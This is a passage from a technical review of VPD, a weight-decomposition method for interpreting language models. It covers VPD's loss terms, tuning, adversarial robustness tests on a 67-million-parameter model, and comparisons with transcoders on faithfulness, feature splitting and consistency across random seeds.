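A search without limits would reject decompositions that seem reasonable. When a model holds many circuits in superposition, the inactive ones still add a little noise to the output. For example, if half of 100 inactive circuits raise some score by 0.01 and the other half lower it by 0.01, their effects cancel. With random masks, their total is typically about 0.03 above or below zero. But a search that removes all the negative ones and keeps all the positive ones reaches 0.5, which could well change the output.

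Bushnaq and colleagues would prefer to call these circuits unimportant, since the model isn't really using them. They concede that the circuits have some effect, so a description that omits them isn't completely faithful to the model. But they think a much shorter description is usually worth a small loss of accuracy.

To stop the search from adapting too closely to one text, the evaluation requires each subcomponent to have the same *r* on every text in a batch. Accidental noise differs from text to text, so the search can't exploit all of it with one shared set of values, whereas a systematic flaw will affect many texts in the same way. The restriction also resembles how someone might use the decomposition. To erase a model's knowledge of biology, for example, they would remove one fixed set of subcomponents and then run the edited model on all kinds of text.

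Restarting the search on each batch would take too many steps during training, so VPD keeps one set of *r* values from batch to batch and updates it three times on each. Every position in every text of the batch has its own values, about 1.3 billion numbers in total. These values can't adapt to any text for long, because each batch contains new texts.

The saved values could get stuck at a point where they no longer do any damage. The training loss would then look good even if the decomposition were poor. Evaluation therefore starts with new values on each batch and takes more steps than training does.

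It is unclear how many steps of the adversarial search a good decomposition should withstand. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest asking which removals people are likely to make in practice, and on which texts. That is sensible, but it doesn't give a number, and their own decomposition withstands a short search much better than a long one.

### One training step and five losses

Each step of training uses 64 texts of 512 tokens and goes as follows:

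1. Run the original model, and store its predictions and the inputs to its 24 matrices.
2. Feed those inputs to the predictor to get the importance of every subcomponent at every token.
3. Run the model with random masks and compare its predictions with the stored ones.
4. Update the saved adversarial values of *r*, run the model with those masks and compare again.
5. Add the penalties, then adjust the subcomponents and the predictor to reduce the total.

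Bushnaq and colleagues ran 400,000 such steps, after 400 initial steps that served only to bring the sum of the subcomponents close to the original weights.

The table gives the five losses. In the formulas, *n* is the number of tokens in the batch and *N* is the number of weights in the 24 matrices. For each subcomponent, *s* is the sum of *g*^*p* over the tokens in the batch. If every importance is 0 or 1, *s* is the number of tokens that need the subcomponent.

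| Loss | Formula | Purpose | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Average KL divergence from the original, with *r* chosen to maximise it | Keep the output the same under the most damaging removals | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Average KL divergence from the original, with *r* random | Keep the output the same under typical removals, and stop training from stalling early on | 0.5 |
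| Importance minimality | (1/*n*) Σ *s*, over all subcomponents | Use few subcomponents per token | 0.0002 |
| Frequency minimality | (1/*n*) Σ *s* log₂(1 + *s*), over all subcomponents | Break up subcomponents that do several jobs | 0.0001 |
| Delta penalty | (1/*N*) Σ Δ², over all weights | Keep the remainder small | 10,000,000 |

The coefficients cover a wide range because the losses have very different scales. At the end of training, the average squared entry of Δ was only 0.0000024, but multiplied by its coefficient of ten million, it accounted for 24 of the total loss of 24.6. The total is therefore a poor guide to the quality of a run. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend watching the adversarial loss in evaluation and the average number of subcomponents used per token (L0) instead.

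The exponent *p* in the two minimality losses changes during training. Ideally, the losses would count the subcomponents with an importance above zero, but a count changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't reduce it. A small *p* approximates a count. An importance of 0.1 contributes 0.01 to the loss when *p* = 2 and 0.40 when *p* = 0.4, while an importance of 1 contributes 1 in both cases.

The exponent also determines whether the penalty is lower when importance is spread out or concentrated. When *p* = 2, two subcomponents with an importance of 0.5 each have a total penalty of 0.5, half that of one subcomponent with an importance of 1. When *p* = 0.4, the pair's penalty is 1.52, so concentrating importance in one subcomponent gives a lower penalty.

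The SPD experiments had shown that training is much easier with a large *p*, so VPD starts *p* at 2.0 and lowers it linearly to 0.4. Five-eighths of the way through, *p* reaches 1, where the preference changes from spreading to concentrating. More subcomponents drop to zero importance as *p* falls, so L0 starts high and is a poor guide to the final result until late in the run.

### What the frequency penalty does

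The frequency penalty discourages subcomponents that combine unrelated jobs. Suppose a subcomponent does one job on four tokens of a batch and another job on four different tokens, with an importance of 1 on each token. Its *s* is 8. If VPD splits it into one subcomponent per job, each has an *s* of 4. The importance loss is 8 before the split and 4 + 4 = 8 after it, so this loss does not favour splitting.

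The training code combines the importance and frequency losses into a single cost per subcomponent:

*s* + 0.5 *s* log₂(1 + *s*)

The penalty for the combined subcomponent is 8 + 4 × 3.17 = 20.7. The total for the two separate ones is 2 × (4 + 2 × 2.32) = 17.3, so splitting now lowers the penalty. Splitting a subcomponent that has only one job would double the penalty to 41.4 if the model needs both halves on all eight tokens.

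The pressure to split is weaker for subcomponents that the model needs often. If the model needs a subcomponent on a tenth of the 32,768 tokens in a batch, splitting it into two, each needed half as often, lowers the penalty by about 7 percent, compared with 16 percent in the small example.

Bushnaq and colleagues chose this formula largely by trial and error, but they also give a theoretical argument for the logarithm. The more often a model uses a subcomponent, the more precisely we have to store it to keep the total error down. Suppose the harm per use grows with the square of the rounding error, and each extra bit of precision halves that error. If the model uses the subcomponent 16 times as often, two extra bits compensate, because they reduce the rounding error to a quarter and the harm per use to a sixteenth. The number of bits therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of uses.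 Counting those bits once per use gives a total that grows roughly as *s* log *s*. The argument assumes that an error in any subcomponent does about the same harm on any token, which is probably not quite true.

On its own, the penalty would encourage far too much splitting. Eight subcomponents that are each needed on one token have a total penalty of only 12, less than either arrangement above. The lowest-penalty decomposition would have a separate part for every token, which is the lookup table again. The any-combination rule prevents this, because copies of one mechanism interfere when more than one of them is on, as in the network with a single weight. The result therefore depends on how well the penalty and this rule are balanced.

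### Settings that need tuning by hand

Applying VPD to a new model usually requires adjusting at least six settings. The importance coefficient, the main learning rate and the learning rate of the adversarial search typically need the most tuning. The others are the frequency coefficient, the number of subcomponents and the delta coefficient. Bushnaq and colleagues give advice on each, based on this model and a range of toy models.

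The decomposition collapses and reproduces the model poorly if the importance coefficient is too high, and too many subcomponents are active at once if it is too low. The suggested frequency coefficient is half the importance coefficient. Setting the frequency coefficient too low tends to give fewer subcomponents, each with several meanings. Raising it also makes the decomposition sparser, so the importance coefficient may then need to be lowered. The delta coefficient is easier to choose, and setting it far too high does little harm.

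To choose the number of subcomponents, they recommend starting with too many and checking the average importance of each at the end of a trial run. Average importance usually drops sharply between the subcomponents in use and the spare ones. They say VPD seems to work best with no more than about twice as many subcomponents as it needs, although their own run had nearly four times as many as it ended up using. Larger models will probably need a larger predictor, and deeper ones may need more steps in the adversarial search.

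Bushnaq and colleagues check the model's output when only the important subcomponents are running, but they warn against tuning these settings by training on that measure. They say VPD could then reach an almost perfect score without capturing any more of the model's computation. The predictor sees the whole text, including the token that the model has to predict, so it could switch on subcomponents that produce the right answer. The adversarial test makes this much harder, because the subcomponents for wrong answers might be on as well.

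Even researchers who have worked on the method haven't settled on a training recipe. In their variant, Vigouroux and Sharkey stopped lowering *p* at 1.0. They introduced the adversarial loss after 80 percent of training for a four-layer model and after 20 percent for a twelve-layer one.

This need for tuning makes it hard to interpret poor results on other models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied VPD to one matrix in each of three language models. They showed a language model five text examples, four from one subcomponent and one from another, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. The model was right 37 percent of the time for subcomponents from GPT-2 small, 20 percent for Gemma-2-2B and 22 percent for Qwen-3-8B, so in the two larger models the subcomponents had almost no recognisable meaning.

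Cao and colleagues argue that VPD's signal is too indirect in deep models, because VPD judges a matrix by the model's final output, many layers later. When they added a loss on the matrix's own output, the rates rose to 43, 25 and 24 percent. The small gains in the larger models suggest that the indirect signal is at most part of the problem. They also report that VPD's losses on the removals and on the sum of the weights had mixed effects, and they left both out of their own method. They were testing VPD as a competitor to that method, and each of their models would have needed its own settings. Their results give reason for caution about using VPD on larger models, but they don't show which part of VPD causes the problem.

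VPD also has a problem that tuning can't solve. It shortens only the description of the weights used at each token, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues want a short description of what the model computes, including its nonlinear steps. A subcomponent can have rank one and rarely be needed, yet still be hard to understand if its effect on the neurons it feeds depends on many other subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues call rank and frequency proxies for simplicity, and say these proxies may also fail in ways they haven't yet identified.

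## The 67-million-parameter model and how faithfully its parts reproduce it

To test VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer language model on an uncopyrighted subset of the Pile, a large public collection of text and code. Training took 100,000 steps and covered about 52 billion tokens.

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices, which contain 28 million of its 67 million weights. They did not decompose the other weights, about 39 million, which belong to the table that gives each token its starting list of 768 numbers. The model uses the same table at the end to turn the residual stream into a score for every possible next token.

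Of the 38,912 subcomponents available, 9,972 are alive, which here means that their average importance is above one in a million. At a typical token, 205 of them have an importance above zero. The layers differ a good deal (the numbering starts at 0):

| Layer | Available | Alive | In use per token | Share of alive in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 | 2.2% |
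| 2 | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 | 2.6% |
| Total | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 | 2.1% |

The 205 subcomponents in use average between eight and nine for each of the 24 matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues advise that the number in use should be well below the matrix's rank, since otherwise the decomposition hardly simplifies anything. The rank here can be as high as 768, so this decomposition easily meets that standard. Each subcomponent takes 1,536 numbers in an attention matrix and 3,840 in an MLP matrix, so the 205 in use contain at most 3 percent as many numbers as the original matrices.

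That saving applies to one token at a time. All the alive subcomponents together contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, about as many as the weights they replace.

The team also trained and decomposed a two-layer model of the same design on the SimpleStories dataset. They describe its parts, and their diagrams of how those parts influence one another, as cleaner than those of the larger model. They offer this as an impression rather than a measurement, and point out that the stories are much less varied than the Pile. The smaller model also has half as many layers, so we can't tell whether the cleaner results come from the simpler text or the shallower network.

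### Running the model on its parts

If the predictor has picked the right subcomponents, the model should still work when only those are running. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by measuring cross-entropy loss under several mask settings. They left out the remainder Δ in every case except the original model.

| Masks | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
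| All subcomponents fully on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each subcomponent scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

With every subcomponent on and Δ removed, the loss barely changes, so the subcomponents together account for nearly all of the model's ability. This doesn't test the importances, though, because no subcomponent is turned off. Random masks test them only partially, since they leave the unimportant subcomponents about half on.

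With only the important subcomponents running, the loss rises by between 0.23 and 0.31, depending on the cut-off. A rise from 2.71 to 2.94 lowers the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct next token from 6.7 percent to 5.3 percent.

In the table, dropping the subcomponents with an importance between 0 and 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the loss. Dropping those between 0.1 and 0.5 adds another 0.07, so the model uses at least some subcomponents of intermediate importance.

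### What a small rise in loss costs

The last column of the table, pretraining compute recovered, expresses the 0.23 increase in loss in terms of training compute. It is the share of its training compute that the original model had used when its loss was the same as the masked model's. The model running on only its important subcomponents scores 11.8 percent, meaning it predicts text about as well as the original did after 11,800 of its 100,000 training steps.

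The percentage is so low because loss falls quickly at the start of training and slowly afterwards. A model that gives all 50,277 tokens the same probability has a loss of 10.8. The original model's loss fell from roughly that level to 3.02 in the first 8 percent of training, then from 3.02 to 2.71 in the other 92 percent. The last 18 percent lowered it by only about 0.01. An increase of 0.2 or 0.3 is therefore equivalent to undoing most of the training run.

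Two models with the same loss can have different skills, so the important subcomponents may still contain some of what the model learned after step 11,800, and the masked model may be less accurate elsewhere instead. Bushnaq and colleagues also compared samples of generated text and found that the masked versions behaved much like the original in most cases. That is mildly reassuring, but a few samples would probably not reveal the loss of rarer skills.

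Few researchers report pretraining compute recovered. The only other figure the team knows of is 10 percent, for a sparse autoencoder with 16 million entries that replaced a single layer's activations in GPT-4. They say VPD compares favourably because it recovers 8 to 27 percent while decomposing a whole model.

I would not put much weight on this comparison. The 27 percent comes from random masks, which leave the unimportant subcomponents partly on, whereas an autoencoder's inactive entries contribute nothing. The fairer figure for VPD is 8 to 12 percent, about the same as the autoencoder's. VPD reaches it on a whole model rather than one layer, but that model is much smaller than GPT-4.

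The measure also depends on how long each model was trained relative to its size, as Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Their model was trained on nearly 800 tokens per weight. Late in a run that long, the loss hardly changes, so a small increase in loss corresponds to a large share of the training compute. This could make VPD look worse than it is.

### Changes that the loss misses

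Cross-entropy loss can stay low while a model's behaviour changes, as in the earlier example with "his" and "her". Random masks raise the loss by 0.13, but the KL divergence from the original model's predictions is 0.24, even in a test that masks only a random selection of matrices at a time. The divergence would be the same if the original model gave two words a probability of 50 percent each and the masked model gave them about 81 and 19 percent.

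The model's internal activations change too. VPD trains only on the final output, so it could reach the right output through different internal activations. For comparison, the team trained another version with an extra loss for matching the original activations. Its mean squared error on the activations was 0.33 under random masks, compared with 0.41 for the main decomposition. This fairly small difference suggests that VPD stays about as close to the original activations as it can without sacrificing its other goals. The error rises to 0.85 when the importances are used as masks.

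Bushnaq and colleagues don't want this error to be zero, because they think some of what an activation contains is interference that doesn't affect the output. A perfect match would have to reproduce that interference too.

### Searching for harmful removals

Random masks test only typical removals. For a harder test, the team ran the adversarial search on 128 texts of 512 tokens each, and measured the KL divergence from the original model after different numbers of steps:

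| Search steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

Even the 20-step result is a large change. In the example with two equally likely words, a divergence of 0.83 would mean a shift from 50 percent each to 95 and 5 percent. Bushnaq and colleagues note with some surprise that the text generated under these masks isn't complete nonsense.

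Longer searches break the model, raising its divergence from the original to 25. A model that ignored the text and gave every token the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. At 25, the altered model gives almost no probability to tokens that are likely under the original. The search causes this without changing any subcomponent that has an importance of 1.

Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition is less robust than they would like. Removing parts classed as unimportant typically does moderate damage, but removing some combinations of them is catastrophic, so they are not strictly unimportant. Finding those combinations takes a deliberate search.

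There are at least two possible reasons for the collapse. The predictor may have missed subcomponents the model relies on, which would mean the decomposition is wrong about how the model operates. Or thousands of subcomponents may each have a tiny accidental effect that a search can add up. In that case, the decomposition could still be a good description of what the model normally does.

### How much robustness to ask for

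Bushnaq and colleagues argue that even a good decomposition would fail a test that allowed an unlimited search, because the search could add up the slight interference from many inactive circuits.

The gap between typical and worst-case removals grows with the number of parts. Suppose that *N* inactive parts each move a score by ε, half of them up and half down. The typical shift under random masks is

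ε √(*N*/12)

while the worst choice of masks shifts the score by ε*N*/2. The worst case is therefore √(3*N*) times as large as the typical one. That is 17 times for 100 parts, and about 170 times for the roughly 9,800 alive subcomponents that the model doesn't need at a typical token.

The figure of 170 is only an illustration, because real subcomponents differ in size and aren't independent of one another. But the illustration shows that a decomposition can do terribly in the worst case and still do decently under random masks. It also suggests that larger models, which will presumably have more parts, may do worse under an unlimited search however good their decompositions are.

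This argument is less convincing as an explanation of the published results, because the search had to use the same value of *r* for a subcomponent on every text in the batch. That should have limited its ability to exploit accidental noise, yet the divergence still reached 40. The search may have found noise that happened to add up across those 128 texts, or it may have found systematic flaws. One could check by applying the masks from one batch to new texts, where the damage should mostly disappear if it came from noise.

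The team thinks interference is only part of the reason the decomposition isn't more robust. They suspect a much more robust one is possible, and call their current search relatively primitive. One suggestion is to focus the search on combinations of subcomponents that are important for other texts in the same batch. This seems sensible, because such combinations arise whenever someone merges explanations of several predictions into one. They say it is still unclear whether the decomposition is robust enough for such merging.

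They also suggest replacing the predictor's largely binary outputs with a sliding scale. The predictor would estimate how detailed a description must be before it should include each subcomponent. Readers could then choose between a short, rough account of a prediction and a longer, more accurate one. This would at least make the trade-off explicit, since a part with a small effect would no longer have to count as either needed or unneeded.

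### Interference in a trained model

The team bases its case for tolerating interference on theoretical toy models. Turner, Wu and Batson of Anthropic measured how much interference a trained language model contains in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026). They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, then used a transcoder to describe its MLP layer in terms of 4,096 features.

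They next calculated what they call virtual weights, which measure how strongly each unit directly affects each of the others, such as how much an input token raises the score of an output token. There are about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the number of real weights, and they all depend on a residual stream of only 256 numbers. Training can't set each one separately, so some end up with values that serve no purpose.

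For example, the model correctly predicts that "E" follows "IN" at the end of ACETYLCHOLINE. But the largest virtual weight directly from "IN" to an output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the model's prediction, the prediction gets worse.

The researchers scored virtual weights in two ways. A weight's effectiveness is an estimate of the KL divergence that would result from removing it. For a weight *w* leading to output token *j*, the formula is

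½ *w*² E[*s*² *p*ⱼ (1 − *p*ⱼ)]

where *s* is how active the source is, *p*ⱼ is the probability the model gives to the token, and E is an average over the data. Take *s* = 1. A weight of 3 leading to a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of 0.0000045. A weight of only 0.5 leading to a token with a probability of 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.026. Large weights can thus be almost irrelevant if the rest of the network has already ruled out their token, which is the usual situation for "utions".

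A weight's helpfulness is the average increase in loss when the researchers remove it. A negative value means that the weight does harm.

Most of the virtual weights had very little effect on the loss. Removing the least effective 70 percent raised it by about 0.01, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.07. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 48 percent were helpful on average and about 39 percent were harmful, although many effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful, and the total harm in the sample was about 8 percent of the total help.

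The sample gives a rough estimate of how much interference raises the whole model's loss. If the effects add up, the harmful weights among all 331 million raise it by about 0.5. The model's loss is about 4.9 lower than that of a model that gives every token the same probability, so interference hurts performance noticeably but not severely.

These results support the premise behind the team's argument, since at least one trained language model works reasonably well despite containing a vast number of small interactions that do no good. Transformer Circuits Thread also states that the parts found by methods such as VPD will show similar interference when researchers calculate virtual weights between them, but the study doesn't measure this.

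The study also doesn't establish that interference caused the collapse in the adversarial test. The researchers removed virtual weights one at a time or in order of effectiveness, and didn't search for the most damaging combination. They measured each weight's helpfulness with everything else in place, so a search that removed thousands of parts that normally cancel out could do more damage than the estimate of 0.5. Virtual weights also differ from subcomponents, because removing a subcomponent changes the model's real weights in a definite way, while removing a single virtual weight doesn't correspond to any such edit.

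### Checks by other groups

The people who decomposed the 67-million-parameter model also made all the measurements of the decomposition. They have released their code, the trained model and the decomposition, so others could repeat the tests. But as of October 2026, no outside group seems to have published a rerun or a detailed critique.

The closest work is by Cao and colleagues, who trained VPD from scratch on single matrices from three other models. They used 2 billion tokens per matrix and kept an average of 32 subcomponents per matrix active at each token, nearly four times as many as in the Pile model. In Gemma-2-2B, the subcomponents were often active on the same tokens. For an average pair, the tokens that activated both made up 44 percent of those that activated either, compared with 3 percent for their own method. This adds to doubts about how well VPD transfers to larger models,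 but it doesn't show whether the results for the released decomposition would hold up.

The adversarial test would be the most useful one to repeat. Its outcome may depend on details such as the size of the search steps and how many texts must share the same masks. An outside group could vary both without training a new decomposition.

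## Comparison with transcoders

A loss of 2.94 instead of 2.71 is hard to judge without results from another method on the same model. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the MLP layers of their 67-million-parameter model. The comparison does not cover the attention layers.

The main test replaces all four MLP layers at once and measures how much the cross-entropy loss rises. For VPD, the replacement consists of the subcomponents that the predictor marks as important. Any method can lower the loss by using more parts, so the team plotted the rise in loss against the number of active parts. They trained transcoders with dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 entries, and with an average of 8, 16, 32 or 64 active entries per token. For VPD, each importance cut-off gives a different point on the plot.

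### What counts as one active part

An active transcoder entry and an active VPD subcomponent are different kinds of object. An entry in a per-layer transcoder reads from the residual stream and writes back to it, so it covers the whole route through an MLP layer, while a subcomponent covers only one of the layer's two matrices. An entry in a cross-layer transcoder has a separate write direction for each layer it affects.

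Bushnaq and colleagues counted in three ways to check that the result didn't depend on the counting method. The table gives each count for a case in which every transcoder layer, or every VPD matrix, has ten active parts. Cross-layer entries are assumed to write to their own layer and all later ones.

| Count | Per-layer transcoder | Cross-layer transcoder | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parts per layer or matrix | 10 | 10 | 10 |
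| Active parts behind the last MLP layer's output | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Numbers in all active parts, four layers | 61,440 | 107,520 | 307,200 |

In this example, the three methods are equal on the first count. On the third, VPD uses five times as many numbers as the per-layer transcoder, because its parts are larger and there are twice as many of them. In the actual experiment, VPD had the smaller rise in loss at a given sparsity on all three counts. The result on the third count is the most impressive because that count is the least favourable to VPD.

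### Advantages on VPD's side

In this first comparison, each method used its usual training objective. Transcoders were trained to match each layer's output, and VPD was trained to match the model's final predictions. The test scores both on predictions, which Bushnaq and colleagues concede is arguably unfair to the transcoders.

Work on larger models suggests that the difference in objectives matters. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tests a replacement for an MLP layer that keeps only the layer's most active neurons and passes the result through one trained linear map. This replacement reproduces the layer's output much less accurately than a transcoder does, but it changes the model's predictions less. Some of what transcoders learn therefore seems to have little effect on predictions. The result also suggests that the model's own neurons would have been a useful third comparison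 in the VPD experiment.

VPD was also trained on about 26 times as many tokens as the transcoders (about 13 billion versus 500 million). More training might not have helped the transcoders much, but the comparison doesn't show this.

VPD's large predictor is another advantage, because it selects parts using information from the whole model and the whole text. A per-layer transcoder selects its active entries using only one layer's input at one token. None of the three counts includes the predictor. It can't produce outputs itself, but a good selection can carry a lot of information.

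The transcoders were also fairly plain. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) found that adding a direct linear path from a transcoder's input to its output lowered the reconstruction error without making the features harder to interpret.

To remove the difference in objectives, Bushnaq and colleagues trained a second set of transcoders end to end, so that they, like VPD, learned to match the model's final predictions. VPD's overall lead then disappeared. The best transcoders now did better than VPD, but only when they received the same kind of input in the test as in training.

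### Training on one kind of input and testing on another

When transcoders replace several layers, the clean-input setting gives each one the residual stream as the original model computed it. The error-propagating setting instead gives each one the altered stream, which includes the errors of earlier transcoders. A third setting replaces only one layer at a time. Transcoders that imitated every layer perfectly would do equally well in all three settings.

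The team trained transcoders in each setting and then tested them in the others. The figures are rises in cross-entropy loss, and those for the transcoders are for the per-layer kind:

| Training | Same setting in the test | Different setting in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 with errors passed on |
| Errors passed on | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 with clean inputs |
| One layer at a time | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 with all four layers replaced |
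| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

A rise of 0.18 in loss lowers the typical probability of the correct next token from 6.7 percent to 5.6 percent. A rise of 2.9 to 3.5 lowers it to between 0.2 and 0.4 percent, so the transcoders trained on clean inputs are almost useless in the other setting. Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern.

Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors. Suppose the first MLP layer should add 5 along some direction, but its transcoder adds only 4. A second transcoder that always reads the altered stream can learn to add the missing 1 whenever the value there is 4. The final prediction is then right, although neither transcoder imitates its layer. If the second transcoder reads the clean stream instead, the value is 5, which was rare in its training, and its correction may no longer be right.

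This matters because people use transcoders to learn what the original layers do. The main motivation stated in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) is to describe MLP layers in a way that doesn't depend on the particular input. A description that fails when the other layers' errors change falls short of that goal.

A simpler explanation is that the jointly trained transcoders handled unfamiliar inputs badly. The transcoders trained one layer at a time help to separate this explanation from compensation. They had also read only clean inputs, but they couldn't learn to compensate, because every other layer was intact during their training. With all four in place, they raised the loss by 0.56 to 0.99. That is only a little more than four times their loss on single layers, roughly what four separate errors would add up to. Unfamiliar inputs may explain some of that rise,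 but they don't explain a rise of 3. Compensation is the better explanation for the jump with the jointly trained transcoders, and it results from how the team trained them rather than from anything inherent to transcoders.

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) reports a case without the problem. Its transcoder adapters learn only how the MLP layers of a reasoning model differ from those of the model it came from. Replacing some of the layers always changed the predictions less than replacing all of them, which would be unlikely if the adapters relied heavily on one another's errors. But the task is easier here, since the shared part of each layer stays in place.

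### How much VPD's stability proves

VPD's loss rose by about the same amount in every setting. Bushnaq and colleagues say this is because VPD's parts, unlike a transcoder's, always run in the original architecture, and because the random masks in its training already expose it to situations much like all of the test settings.

The second reason weakens the comparison somewhat. VPD was trained for every version of the test, while each transcoder was trained for only one. Transcoders trained on a random mixture of the settings would make the comparison fairer, but the experiment didn't include any. VPD's predictor also takes the original model's activations as input during training. If it did so in these tests too, earlier errors never affected which subcomponents VPD switched on, whereas they did affect which entries the transcoders selected.

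With VPD, replacing one MLP layer raised the loss by at least 0.32 on average, and replacing all four raised it by at most 0.42. If errors in different layers simply added up, replacing four would raise the loss about four times as much as replacing one. The rise was only 0.23 in the earlier test, which used only the important subcomponents of all 24 matrices, including those in attention. The reason for these differences is unclear.

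VPD's stability comes with a higher loss. With an average of 16 active entries and clean inputs, per-layer transcoders raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. Bushnaq and colleagues regard this gap as an expected consequence of faithfulness, because a replacement that is allowed to compensate for errors will beat one that isn't. Compensation may explain part of the gap, but it can't explain all of it, because the transcoders trained one layer at a time had no errors to compensate for and also beat VPD in their own setting.

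### More capacity without more parts

The next experiment tested for feature splitting by giving each method more capacity. The team trained VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents (about 19,000 to 156,000). Between 6,500 and 7,000 were alive in every run, and sparsity and reconstruction stayed about the same. By contrast, the transcoders used nearly all their entries, whether they had 4,000 or 32,000.

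The count of 6,500 to 7,000 is lower than the 9,972 reported for the main decomposition, even though the run at the original size is that same decomposition. This test counts subcomponents that are active at least once per million tokens, while the main count includes those with an average importance above one in a million. As stated, this test's criterion should give the higher number, because a subcomponent can only exceed that average if it is active on more than one token in a million. The test may have used a stricter cut-off for activity or counted only the MLP subcomponents. The comparison between the four runs holds as long as they all used the same rule.

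VPD avoids splitting because it tests the parts that it marks as unneeded. For example, a mechanism that copies everything in a plane needs two rank-one parts. One could instead cover the plane with twelve parts whose directions are 15 degrees apart, and switch on only the one closest to the current input. For an input along one of these directions, that single part gives exactly the right output, so the split version looks sparser, with one active part instead of two.

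A transcoder can make this trade freely, because its inactive entries contribute nothing. In VPD, the other eleven parts may be partly on. The twelve parts also add up to six times the original mechanism, so the remainder Δ has to subtract five times the mechanism to keep the total correct. If a test removes Δ and leaves the eleven parts half on, the output is 3.5 times as long as it should be. If the eleven parts are on by different amounts, the output usually also points in the wrong direction. The penalty on a large Δ further discourages this arrangement.

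A rising number of entries could also mean that the larger transcoders had found new features. To check, Bushnaq and colleagues compared write directions between small and large versions of each method, counting two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was above 0.5. In the small per-layer transcoder, 57.0 percent of entries had more than one match in the large one, compared with 2.7 percent between the smallest and largest VPD runs. Both comparisons involve an eightfold increase in capacity.

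The 57 percent figure is good evidence that the transcoders split features. The 2.7 percent figure is weaker evidence that VPD doesn't, because VPD's parts often have no close match even between runs of the same size, as the next test shows, and a part with no match can't have two. The constant number of alive subcomponents is better evidence that VPD doesn't split features. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have seen the same pattern in every model they have decomposed with VPD or SPD, including the one trained on SimpleStories.

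*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports, by contrast, that splitting doesn't appear by default in its transcoders. In one dictionary of 262,000 features for a model with 4 billion parameters, a neuron that had any matching features typically had two, usually one for its positive activations and one for its negative activations, with an occasional extra copy. The models, dictionaries and tests all differ, so both findings could be correct. But reruns with another random seed suggest that the larger transcoders in that paper don't find many new mechanisms either.

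### Do reruns find the same parts?

If a network has one true set of mechanisms, a good method should find it from any random starting point. Bushnaq and colleagues ran each method with five different seeds. For every part in one run, they found the most similar part in another run and recorded the cosine between the two, then averaged these cosines. An average of 1 would mean that every part had an exact counterpart.

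| Method | Average best match |
|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder, usual training | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, usual training | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoder, end to end | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, end to end | 0.35 |
| VPD, read directions | 0.52 |
| VPD, write directions | 0.48 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
| VPD, subcomponents grouped into components | 0.32 |
| VPD before training, read or write directions | 0.13 |
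| VPD before training, whole subcomponents | 0.01 |

VPD's scores are still low, but they are well above those of its random starting points, so the runs have something in common. A cosine of 0.48 corresponds to an angle of about 61 degrees, and 0.81 to about 36 degrees.

The score for whole subcomponents is lower because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of two cosines:

cos(*u v*ᵀ, *u*′*v*′ᵀ) = cos(*u*, *u*′) × cos(*v*, *v*′)

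Two subcomponents whose read and write directions each agree at 0.5 therefore agree at only 0.25 as matrices. The matrix figure is more relevant to whether a particular subcomponent will reappear, because a subcomponent is defined by both directions together.

Bushnaq and colleagues compare VPD mainly with end-to-end transcoders, since both train on the final output. VPD's directions are slightly more consistent than those of end-to-end transcoders, but much less consistent than those of transcoders with their usual training. The per-layer score falls from 0.81 to 0.44 when transcoders train on the final output instead, which suggests that this objective causes much of the instability. Repeating VPD with several seeds and an added loss on internal activations would test this.

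Ordinary transcoders may not keep their high score as their dictionaries grow. That score comes from dictionaries of 4,000 entries, in a model whose MLP layers have 3,072 neurons each. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* counts the features that reappear under a second seed, with both directions matching at a cosine above 0.7. In one layer of the 4-billion-parameter model, 9,800 features reappeared in a dictionary of 32,000 (about 30 percent), compared with 22,000 in a dictionary of one million (about 2 percent).

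In the smaller of those dictionaries, 7,600 of the 9,800 stable features closely matched single neurons. In a related run, the features that matched no neuron often stayed close to their random starting directions. So transcoders may score well on consistency largely because their features align with the same neurons in every run.

Very different results can also produce the same average. VPD would score about 0.5 if half its directions recurred exactly and the rest were arbitrary, or if all of them recurred roughly. In the first case, researchers could use only the stable half. Counting close matches, as was done for the larger transcoders, would distinguish the two cases.

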